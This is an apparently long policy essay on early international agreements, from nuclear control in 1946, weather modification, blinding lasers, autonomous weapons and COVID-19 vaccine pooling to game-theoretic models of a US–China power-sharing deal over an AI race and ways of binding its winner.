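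## Has acting early helped in rules for weapons and vaccines?

Governments have argued about the climate for more than thirty years, partly because the damage builds up slowly. A new weapon or vaccine can change a country's prospects within months, so governments that want to agree before the winners are known have to move fast. The United States moved fast on nuclear energy in 1946, but by then everyone knew it was ahead.

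### The bomb in 1946

The financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for controlling atomic energy to a new United Nations commission on 14 June 1946, eleven months after the first atomic test. He told the delegates they were there to choose between life and death (Williams, 2005).

The plan grew out of a report that a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had finished in March. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the committee's expert advisers, who proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb. It would spread its plants across countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed. In effect, the advisers were trying to give the great powers equal outside options.

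Baruch made the plan tougher (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). He left mining to private companies and wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with his own plan.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
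| American bombs | Given up at the last stage | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Dangerous plants | Run by an international authority | Left with states, under two UN committees |
| Violations | Punished without any Security Council veto | Punished under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

Each government wanted the other to give up its main advantage first. The survey would have shown Washington what uranium and facilities the Soviet Union had, and if the United States had then withdrawn, it would have lost almost nothing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained at the time that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium and the state of its research, and that his own government wanted to learn about both before deciding whether to commit itself. In December the commission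 approved the American plan by 10 votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to defeat it.

Neither government was behind a veil of uncertainty, because both knew which of them had the bomb. They were unsure only how long the American lead would last. In September 1944 two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. A government that believed them might have wanted to insure against losing its lead. But General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the uranium, and one American war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Stalin expected to catch up. The two governments were like the states in the insurance example that each put their own chance of winning at 60 per cent, and so together asked for more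 than there was to share.

The physicist Niels Bohr had tried to start talks earlier, in 1944, before anyone knew whether the bomb would work. He urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and negotiate. Roosevelt mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk. Even if Roosevelt had agreed, he could not have opened the talks without revealing that his country was ahead. When states develop a technology in secret, the leading state may be the only one that knows there is anything to negotiate about.

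Zaidi and Dafoe do not blame the monopoly alone. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes to produce it:

- Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have shown it what to bomb, and could have weakened a closed regime.
- Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil.
- The two governments were already quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran.
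- By the middle of 1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda.

Personality mattered as well. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan, which is one reason he changed it.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Boudreaux and colleagues' view that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The order of the stages supports that reading, but the evidence suggests Stalin would have rejected a fairer plan too. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

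Zaidi and Dafoe list a few very different circumstances in which control might have worked. In one, the superpowers have equal nuclear and conventional forces, which makes a symmetrical bargain easier. This is the closest their study comes to the veil argument, though two equal states may know exactly where they stand. They also warn that their study covers a single case, with much better American sources than Soviet ones.

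In 1968, states agreed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had an initial term of 25 years. It limited the spread of nuclear weapons but let the five countries that already had them keep them.

### Two weapons banned early

Two later treaties banned weapons before armies depended on them. The first, the environmental modification convention of 1977, prohibits attacks that manipulate natural processes, for instance by causing floods or steering storms. The United States had seeded clouds over Indochina from 1967 to 1972, hoping that extra rain would wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. The press exposed the programme, and the Senate called for a ban. In August 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts, and the convention opened for signature less than two years later. Nearly 80 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China.

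In the 1970s nobody knew whether any army would ever be able to control the weather, or which army would do it best. That fits the veil argument, but the uncertainty was largely about whether there was anything to gain. The United States was the only country known to have tried rainmaking on a large scale in war, and it could not show that the results were worth much. The convention also covers only techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. Mexico objected that this wording seemed to allow attacks with smaller effects.

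The second treaty bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. Governments adopted it in Vienna in October 1995 as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. This time the likely winners were visible, since the US military had several such lasers in development and a Chinese state company was offering a portable one at arms fairs. The Pentagon had opposed a ban for years but changed its policy a few weeks before governments adopted the protocol, and it cancelled one of its lasers around the same time.

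The United States and China had little reason to defend blinding lasers. The protocol does not ban the lasers that armies use to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes blind a soldier by accident. A portable blinding laser would also have been fairly easy to copy, and American pilots would have been obvious targets. So even if it was clear which country was ahead, that country could expect to be worse off if everyone had the weapon than if nobody did.

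### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

The same convention has been the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, its members agreed to start drafting rules. Government experts will write a text in 2027 and 2028, and only then will states decide whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

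Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had asked for a draft protocol on AI weapons to be ready in 2027. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the Peruvian diplomat chairing the committee then proposed one by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a mandate. Russia argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty.

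| | Environmental modification | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could governments tell who would gain? | Hardly | Largely | Partly |
| Did the leading armies want the weapon? | Not much | Not much | Yes |
| What could they keep? | Smaller-scale techniques | All other military lasers | Not yet decided |
| Result | Binding ban | Binding ban | Two years of drafting, legal form undecided |

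How much the leading armies want a weapon explains these results better than uncertainty about who will gain from it. The laser ban succeeded even though the leaders were easy to identify. The autonomous weapons talks have stalled despite an early start and some doubt about who will gain. They began in 2013, when hardly any army had used such weapons against people. The great powers have the largest budgets, but cheap drones have helped much smaller forces.

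The consensus rule can't explain the difference by itself, because it applied to the laser protocol too, although the convention then had fewer than half as many parties, which would have made consensus easier to reach. The difficulty of checking compliance may matter more. A drone that chooses its own targets can look identical to one that waits for a human order, and the same software may have civilian uses. A government that accepted a ban could not easily tell whether its rivals were respecting it. Blinding lasers were also hard to inspect, but a state whose rivals cheated would have lost much less.

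### Insurance that rich countries did not need

In 2020 nobody knew which of the experimental COVID-19 vaccines would work. A government that backed the wrong one could be left with nothing, so this was a promising time for governments to insure each other. COVAX, a scheme for buying vaccines jointly, offered a way to do that. It was run by the World Health Organization (WHO), Gavi, which funds vaccination in poorer countries, and CEPI, which funds vaccine research. Richer countries would pay in advance for enough doses to cover 20 per cent of their populations, whichever vaccines succeeded, according to *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19*. Donors would pay for poorer countries' doses.

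About 190 countries joined COVAX, which aimed to provide 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, according to *A new definition for global bioethics*. *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* reports that it delivered 957 million, less than half the target and under a tenth of all the doses given worldwide, and that contracts reserved a fifth of COVAX's doses for high-income countries. By the end of 2021, low-income countries had received only 73 million doses from all sources, less than 1 per cent of the world total.

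Rich countries had meanwhile ordered vaccines early to protect their own supply. *More Pain, More Gain!* counts at least 45 advance purchase agreements that a handful of governments and the EU signed before regulators had approved most of the vaccines.

| | Advance purchase agreements | Immunisation rate by June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9 | 46% |
| United Kingdom | 9 | 49% |
| Canada | 8 | 31% |
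| European Union | 7 | 34% |
| Israel | 5 | 60% |
| Turkey | 3 | 18% |
| Mexico | 2 | 15% |
| Brazil | 2 | 12% |

Israel's result shows that the size and timing of deliveries mattered as well as the number of contracts. But several contracts were a good substitute for a pool. Suppose each experimental vaccine has a 30 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, and COVAX backs ten of them. A country that relies on COVAX has a 97 per cent chance that at least one will work. A country with contracts for two of the ten has a 51 per cent chance on its own, so joining adds 46 percentage points. If it has contracts for nine, its chance is already 96 per cent, and joining adds about one point.

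No government knew which vaccine would succeed, but this uncertainty mattered much less to rich countries than to poor ones, and each government had a good idea of its own place in the queue. Interviews with officials and public health experts, reported in *Expert Views on COVAX and Equitable Global Access to COVID-19 Vaccines*, are consistent with this. Interviewees gave access to vaccines as the main reason for upper-middle-income countries to join COVAX. Argentina, for example, had failed to reach a deal with Pfizer and did not want to depend on the Russian vaccine alone. Some interviewees thought access was a secondary reason for certain high-income countries.

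To attract rich countries, COVAX let them make separate deals with manufacturers. After pressure from the United Kingdom, it also let them choose which of its vaccines to buy. According to *Risky business*, these concessions reduced a buyers' club to an "insurance policy" for countries that might get their vaccines elsewhere. They also made it easy for nearly everyone to sign, so the number of participants, 190, is a poor measure of how much anyone had agreed to share. High-income countries, with 14 per cent of the world's people, reserved more than half of the available doses. They had claims on 83 per cent of Pfizer's doses and 73 per cent of Moderna's, according to *Understanding the challenges to COVID-19 vaccines and treatment options*, while Pfizer agreed to sell COVAX only 40 million.

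*COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* names the separate deals as the main cause of the shortfall. Other problems contributed. COVAX still needed at least $4.6 billion for 2021, and it had relied heavily on a manufacturer in India, whose government restricted exports that spring when infections there soared.

Rich states do sometimes pool their vaccine purchases, as they did in the European Union. France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands could have bought vaccines for themselves, and early in the pandemic they formed their own alliance to do so, as *Between the High Ideals and Reality* recounts. They then bought jointly with the rest of the EU, under rules against competing deals. Most of their partners were also rich, so none of them expected to subsidise the others very much. They already shared institutions and a market that a scramble for doses would have damaged. COVAX required a bigger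 sacrifice from countries with weaker ties to one another.

### Samples in exchange for vaccines

The pandemic led governments to try again with a treaty. On 20 May 2025 WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. Manufacturers would donate at least 10 per cent of their vaccines, tests and medicines during a pandemic and reserve another 10 per cent for WHO at cost. But governments postponed agreement on an annex covering who shares samples of dangerous pathogens and what they get in return, and countries cannot ratify the treaty until they settle it (Sassmannshausen and Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

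Nobody knows which disease will cause the next pandemic or where it will start. It could begin in Europe, so there is real uncertainty about which countries an agreement would favour. But governments have firm expectations about their usual roles. African countries expect to supply samples, and an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo was spreading during the talks. The EU expects its companies to be among those making the vaccines. The roles overlap, though, because China, India and Brazil all make vaccines but belong to the Group for Equity, a bloc of 33 mostly developing countries that wants firmer guarantees of a share of the vaccines.

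The Africa Group proposes that countries keep control of their samples and raw genetic data, and that manufacturers accept a binding contract with WHO before getting access. The EU's alternative would build on existing laboratories and databases, with several routes of access. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the EU opposes the standard contracts that developing countries want. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes a narrower dispute, in which both proposals include binding contracts but the EU does not want the full obligations to apply from the earliest stages of research. The EU fears that applying them so early would slow research and drive companies to get around the system.

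Developing countries are making their own version of the insurance argument. Guyana, speaking for several Caribbean states, wanted benefits that do not depend on "ad hoc negotiations" in the middle of a pandemic. These governments remember sharing samples quickly during COVID-19 and then waiting for vaccines, so they want the benefits promised while manufacturers still need something from them.

It is uncertain how much vaccine manufacturers need countries to send them samples. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories because companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. Four years later WHO's members adopted a framework for influenza under which companies that receive samples promise something in return, such as a share of their vaccines. This agreement came late, when the winners were known, and succeeded because the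 likely losers had something the winners wanted. But in January 2020 Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine from a genetic sequence that Chinese scientists had posted online. If companies can usually get sequences that way, refusing to send a sample is a much weaker threat. Pakistan acknowledged this view in November but replied that availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

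In January 2025, the United States gave a year's notice that it was leaving WHO. Even a complete annex would therefore leave out the government best placed to regulate the US companies Pfizer and Moderna, two of the main suppliers of COVID-19 vaccines.

WHO members missed their first deadline in May 2026 and gave themselves another year. In September a few delegations said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). The ninth round ended on 13 November without a deal, although the Brazilian co-chair saw considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). More rounds are due in January, February and March, and the members still aim to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement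 PABS Annex*, 2026). If a new pandemic began before then, countries would know which of them had the samples and which had the vaccines, and they would bargain from those positions.

### When a state can do without the deal

Not knowing who will win makes a state want an agreement only if it has no good fallback. Even a modest fallback can prevent a deal, as the example of two states with even odds of getting 100 units or 25 shows. Suppose one state has a fallback that it can use only if it refuses to share, and that raises what it gets if it loses. If the fallback guarantees it more than about 34 units, it prefers the gamble to an equal split. The other state would settle for 56.25 of the 125 units, so the first might still accept a larger share. Once the fallback guarantees more than about 43 units, no division suits both, even though the odds are still even and neither state knows which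 will win.

COVAX let countries join while keeping their other options for getting vaccines, so they joined, but the doses went elsewhere. In 1946 both superpowers thought they could manage without a deal on nuclear weapons, the United States because it had the bomb and the Soviet Union because it had a huge army and expected to build its own bomb. Vaccine manufacturers that can download a pathogen's genetic sequence are in a similar position today, though a less secure one, since a country that distrusts them may stop publishing sequences.

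The same reasoning explains the laser ban and the plans for orbital slots in space law. In both cases, everyone could see which countries were ahead, but those countries agreed because they would have been worse off without an agreement.

This explanation becomes circular if the only evidence that a state had a good outside option is its refusal to sign. For COVAX there is separate evidence, because governments signed their purchase agreements before anyone knew how the scheme would turn out. There is less evidence for autonomous weapons. A great power may do well without rules, or it may become less safe as others make cheap copies of its weapons, and its decision depends on which outcome it expects. Governments can misjudge this badly. Some American war planners expected the US atomic monopoly to last until 1956, but it ended in August 1949.

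## What could states gain from an AI agreement made before they know who will lead?

Rich countries had little need for COVAX because they could buy vaccines elsewhere. A state that lost a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, might have no fallback. Some researchers think the winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals. If they are right, and no state can yet be sure of winning, every contender has a reason to insure itself against losing.

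### From company pledges to great powers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI companies could promise to share any profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. He thought the promise would cost a company almost nothing, because no single company was likely to earn that much. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) turned the idea into a sliding scale. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything more.

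In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and owes about $488 billion for the year. They put the expected cost at $649 million for a company that in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of reaching such profits and then keeping them. That is about one and a half times the largest corporate cash donation of 2015. They give a discount rate of about 10 per cent a year. At exactly 10 per cent, the expected cost is nearer $1 billion, but their point that the promise is cheap still holds. If the company had a 50 per cent chance, the expected cost would be fifty times higher.

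A company that signs the Windfall Clause is making an inexpensive gift, because its rivals promise nothing in return. States could insure themselves against losing by exchanging promises. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each agree to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the AI race. They think a state would value a guaranteed 20 per cent of all future power and resources more than a 20 per cent chance of having everything. By the same reasoning, a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning everything should prefer a guaranteed 80 per cent share.

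### A deal between two great powers

In Forethought's March 2026 paper, Moorhouse gives a numerical example in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will end up with 10,000 units and the other with 1. Each country values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, so growing from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as growing from 100 to 1,000.

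On this logarithmic scale, 10,000 units are worth 4 and a single unit is worth 0. A state with probability p of winning therefore values the race at 4p, the same as a certain 10^(4p) units. At even odds, this certainty equivalent is 100 units. Each state then prefers any deal that guarantees it more than 100 units, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 for the two to divide however they like.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other would accept | Surplus |
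|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

In this model, even a state with a 90 per cent chance of winning would accept 40 per cent of the total. It would accept an equal split until its chance reached about 92.5 per cent. So states could still gain a lot from a deal even when they are much less uncertain about who will win.

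### Who would rather wait?

Waiting shrinks the surplus on average, though the surplus could grow if the trailing state caught up. Suppose both states put the American chance of leading at 80 per cent and expect news within a year to move it to either 90 or 70 per cent, with equal probability. The surplus is 8,409 now. Next year it would be 6,016 at 90 per cent or 9,353 at 70 per cent, an average of 7,685. The possible fall is larger than the possible rise because the leader's minimum demand rises more steeply as its odds improve. The states also can't expect the odds to drift back towards even, because their current estimate should already reflect any such expectation.

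The leader may still prefer to wait, because waiting improves its bargaining position on average. Suppose that whenever the states sign, each gets its minimum plus half the surplus. Signing today would give the United States 5,789 units and China 4,211. If they wait, the United States will get either 6,989 or 5,308, leaving China with 3,011 or 4,692. The United States values this gamble at 6,091 and China values it at 3,759, so the United States wants to wait and China wants to sign now.

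China could solve this by offering the United States 6,150 units today and keeping 3,850, which both would prefer to waiting. Forethought argues that the trailing side can always make such an offer and still do better than by waiting, because an early deal preserves surplus that waiting would destroy. The leading side is compensated with a larger share, so nobody has to hand over money before the race ends. Ginzburg's two factions could not make such an offer, which is partly why they waited too long.

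In this example, though, the two states would together lose only about 150 units by waiting a year, or 1.5 per cent of the total. A little distrust, or the hope of better terms later, could easily outweigh that loss. Waiting leads to a large loss only if the race might end before they sign.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

Logarithmic utility implies a strong dislike of risk. The table shows how the surplus changes if utility is instead the square root of resources, as in the earlier insurance example, or if states care only about their average outcome.

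| What the states believe | Logarithm | Square root | Averages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both put the odds at 50–50 | 9,800 | 4,900 | None |
| Both give the same state 90% | 6,016 | 1,763 | None |
| Both give the same state 99% | 879 | 193 | None |
| Each gives itself 60% | 9,498 | 2,704 | None |
| Each gives itself 90% | 2,038 | None | None |

States that care only about their average payoff gain nothing from sharing, and overconfidence can rule out a deal. With logarithmic utility, no division satisfies both states once each puts its own chance of winning above about 92.5 per cent; with square-root utility, the limit is about 70 per cent. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites research on states' tendency to be too optimistic about winning conflicts, so this problem may be common.

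The result also depends on how much the loser would keep. If the loser kept nothing, logarithmic utility would make the gamble infinitely bad, and each state would accept any share, however tiny, to avoid it. It is hard to believe that any government would do so. But suppose the winner would take 9,000 units and the loser would keep 1,000, perhaps because it had enough nuclear weapons to protect itself. At even odds, each state would then value the race at 3,000 units, and the surplus would fall to 4,000.

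States might also insure each other against uncertainty about how much AI will be worth in total, if they differ in attitude to risk. In another of Forethought's examples, each party will have 100 units if AI creates great wealth and 10 if it doesn't, with even odds. The cautious party pays the bolder one 30 units in the good case and receives 8 in the bad one. The bolder party's average rises from 55 to 66, and the cautious party's certainty equivalent rises from about 32 to 35.5. This deal doesn't require doubt about who will lead, so the parties could still make it after the leader became obvious, provided AI's total value remained uncertain.

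### Are governments this cautious about power?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that superintelligence would create so much wealth that leaders who understood this would care less about getting a slightly larger share. This is persuasive for income, since a country that is already a thousand times richer gains less from each extra unit. Power is different because its value depends on what rivals have. A government that mainly wants to be safe from its rival might find 5,000 units each little better than 10 each. It might still sign a deal that split resources equally, but only if it feared losing more than it wanted to win.

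Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him and conclude that it makes little sense to treat such a race as bargaining over shares of a pie. That seems too strong, because a cautious state would want insurance against losing when the winner gains so much. But a government that agrees with Putin may be unwilling to share, since it may see sharing as giving up its reason for trying to win.

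There is little direct evidence on how governments would weigh such a gamble. In 1946 both superpowers preferred their own prospects to a deal. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory study of whether people in a race respond mostly to the danger, their own attitude to risk or their position. The main finding was that falling behind led participants to develop less safely. If political leaders behave the same way, a state could enter the race cautious and become reckless once it fell behind. The participants were individuals, though, and a government has advisers, rivals at home and much more to lose.

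### What if the race itself is dangerous?

Even governments that are not averse to risk could gain from a deal if racing endangered them both. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could lead states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, and that humanity could lose control of AI. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe.

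Suppose a catastrophe would leave both states with nothing and a deal would remove the danger completely. At even odds, each state would expect about 4,250 units from racing and 5,000 from an equal split, a combined gain of about 1,500 from the deal. The gain is still about 1,500 if one state has a 99 per cent chance of winning, because the leader would also lose everything in a catastrophe. This reason for a deal therefore does not depend on the veil of uncertainty. Overconfidence could still prevent a deal, because no split would satisfy both states if each put its own chance of winning above about 59 per cent.

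A joint gain from slowing down doesn't guarantee that anyone will. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when the market is large enough, companies race to build human-level AI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states both pause if they fear catastrophe enough and both race if they fear it too little. At intermediate levels of fear, each may be willing to pause only if the other does, or the leader may pause while the laggard tries to overtake it.

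Uncertainty helps in that model, because states that can't be confident of winning a sprint have more reason to pause. But the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two states are nearly level. So the even odds that make an insurance deal most valuable may also make it hardest to stop racing during negotiations.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible once AI gets ahead of that research. Suppose racing makes profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster than keeping pace with safety research, and carries a constant risk of disaster. Both companies then do better by keeping pace together if that risk is more than about 10 per cent a year. They race when the risk is low,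 and hold back out of self-interest, without any treaty, when it is high. A treaty would probably add most in the middle range, where the companies could end up doing either.

### Is it safer not to know who is ahead?

The veil argument favours signing before states know who will win. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a separate reason to value ignorance that applies even without an agreement.

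In the model, each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams.

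When every team's capability is public, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity level e, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (e = 1), a team that is only 0.1 ahead will therefore cut its safety to 0.1, because its rival could otherwise overtake it by cutting corners. Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, cut fewer corners because they can't tell whether doing so would make a difference. The formulas give the following chances of disaster with two teams.

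| Maximum capability and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, full enmity (e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2, half enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. It is less clear whether teams should know about their rivals, since public information is safer than private in the last row. Reducing enmity helps or makes no difference in every column. A sharing agreement would matter here, because a state that expected to benefit from its rival's success would have less reason to take risks to get there first. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of states, similarly finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up.

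Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck, and find that making capabilities public is then riskier than keeping them private only if small leads are very likely to decide the race. In the case they plot, the threshold is where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. Below that, making capabilities public is safer, because the danger falls more when states learn they are far apart than it rises when they learn they are close.

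The historical examples point both ways on whether knowing who is ahead calms a race. The United States built missiles in a hurry in the late 1950s because it thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Better information would have calmed that race. But when the Americans learned from the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 that they were narrowly behind in space, they sped up.

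Secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer a company can hide its progress, the more it gains by breaking away before its rival can respond. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), poor monitoring turns a shared wish to stop into a war of attrition. States that want a deal therefore need to know whether their rivals are complying, but the inspections that show this may also reveal who is winning.

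### What would they share?

The 10,000 units in Forethought's model could stand for almost anything, but a treaty would have to specify what states are dividing. Revenue is the easiest to divide, and it suits the insurance argument best because extra income matters less to a country as it gets richer. A treaty could borrow the Windfall Clause's sliding scale. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies would use accounting tricks to avoid paying, and governments could do the same. A state that received income but no power would also depend on the winner's continued goodwill.

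The winner might give up less by sharing access to AI systems, because one country's use of them doesn't leave less for another. Forethought mentions a proposal by Goldstein and Salib for the major powers to develop the most advanced AI jointly. But access to the best systems could help a rival catch up, so a leader might offer only weaker ones.

Territory is easier to see and divide, and much of what would be valuable after explosive growth is in space, since the Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country could come to dominate the others by being first to claim resources elsewhere in the solar system. They suggest that restrictions could take effect only once the space economy reaches, for example, 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. Governments might accept such a rule more easily now, while the condition seems remote.

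A deal between two powers would also affect countries that had no part in it. Forethought argues that two powers would preserve more variety in values than one, and would let people compare different systems. That may be true, but the two could divide all 10,000 units and leave everyone else with nothing. Sharing profits more widely would address this better. *Democratising AI* (2023) lists avoiding a wider gap between leading and lagging nations as one aim of such sharing.

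Control is the hardest thing to share, because a state that controlled the most powerful AI could take back everything else it had promised. But the states might not need to divide control equally. Suppose the winner promised to leave the loser with 100 units instead of 1. At even odds, this would raise the value of the race to each state from 100 units to about 995, and the winner would give up 1 per cent of the total. A guarantee of 1,000 units would raise that value to 3,000 and provide 87 per cent of the improvement in utility that an equal split would. If governments are roughly as cautious as the model assumes, a modest guarantee against ruin would give them most of the benefit of an equal split, and the winner would have much less to gain by breaking it than by breaking an equal split.

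## Would the eventual leader keep its promise?

The United States and China might both want to sign a power-sharing deal while neither knows which of them will win the AI race. The winner would then owe the loser vast wealth and could refuse to hand it over. The United States kept to the Outer Space Treaty after reaching the Moon first because it had no use for lunar land, whereas the winner of an AI race could use almost everything it had promised to share.

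States often keep burdensome promises because breaking them would damage their reputation or bring sanctions or retaliation. Forethought points out that these threats don't matter to a state that can gain a decisive strategic advantage by breaking its word.

### When is patience enough?

Without a world government, states can still cooperate if they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose two states share 10 units a year equally. A state that cheats gets 8 units that year, but cooperation then ends and each state gets 2 a year from then on. Let δ be the value today of a unit received next year. Keeping the deal forever is worth 5/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth 8 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the deal is better if

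δ > (8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = 0.5

So each state keeps its promise as long as it values next year's unit at more than half of this year's. Even slow detection can deter cheating. If δ is 0.9, a state gains from cheating only if it can hide it for at least seven years.

This condition fails if cheating is decisive. If the cheater could take all 10 units every year from then on, cheating would be worth 10/(1 − δ), twice as much as cooperating, however patient it was.

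But an attempt to break away might fail. If failure left the cheater with 2 units a year, and it cared only about its average outcome, it would try only if its chance of success was above 37.5 per cent. If it valued outcomes on the logarithmic scale used for the AI deal, it would need a chance of about 57 per cent. States that are cautious enough to want insurance are therefore also less willing to gamble on a breakaway, though caution does not restrain a state that is sure of success.

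Unequal shares that roughly follow power may last longer than equal ones. A leader that kept 7 of the 10 units would need a 62.5 per cent chance of success before it tried, even if it cared only about averages. The other state, with 3 units, would need only 12.5 per cent, but a state well behind may not have even that.

### Would a state want to break away?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a rational state would not want to break an agreement not to build superintelligence, as long as it trusted its rival to comply. Racing, they say, could provoke a war, produce an AI that nobody controls, or give a few people overwhelming power at home. They model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does too. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone should get 2 and its rival 0, but their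 table reverses these two payoffs, which contradicts their description. With the corrected payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in nine.

This is a good argument for restraint before anyone has superintelligence. The argument is much less reassuring about a state that already has superintelligence and is confident of controlling it, because that state might value taking everything at far more than 10. Katzke and Futerman themselves doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a threat to a state's survival. They rely instead on verification, which changes what each state knows about the other but not what either state wants.

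### Four ways to bind the winner

The most familiar remedy is for both sides to grow in step, so that neither gets far enough ahead to break the agreement. Each would retaliate against small violations before they added up. Forethought compares this to the SALT and START treaties on nuclear arsenals, which relied on satellites and on-site inspections. The treaty limiting missile defences also kept both superpowers vulnerable, so that neither could expect to attack safely. Two AI powers could each keep a way to disable the other's systems. Growing in step works only if each side can see the other's resources and capabilities. It fails if a state can build the decisive technology in secret, or if progress is so fast that a small lead becomes decisive before the rival can respond.

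A state could also commit itself by giving an AI system the authority to retaliate against violations even when retaliation no longer served the state's interests, or to damage the state itself if its leaders broke the deal. Forethought likens the first idea to the "Dead Hand", a mechanism for guaranteed nuclear retaliation, but with responses in proportion to the offence. The rival would have to verify how the system would behave in an unprecedented crisis and that nobody had secretly built a way to switch it off, which would be difficult. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that nobody can say with certainty how an AI would act in situations unlike its training. A false alarm could also trigger the retaliation that the system was meant to prevent.

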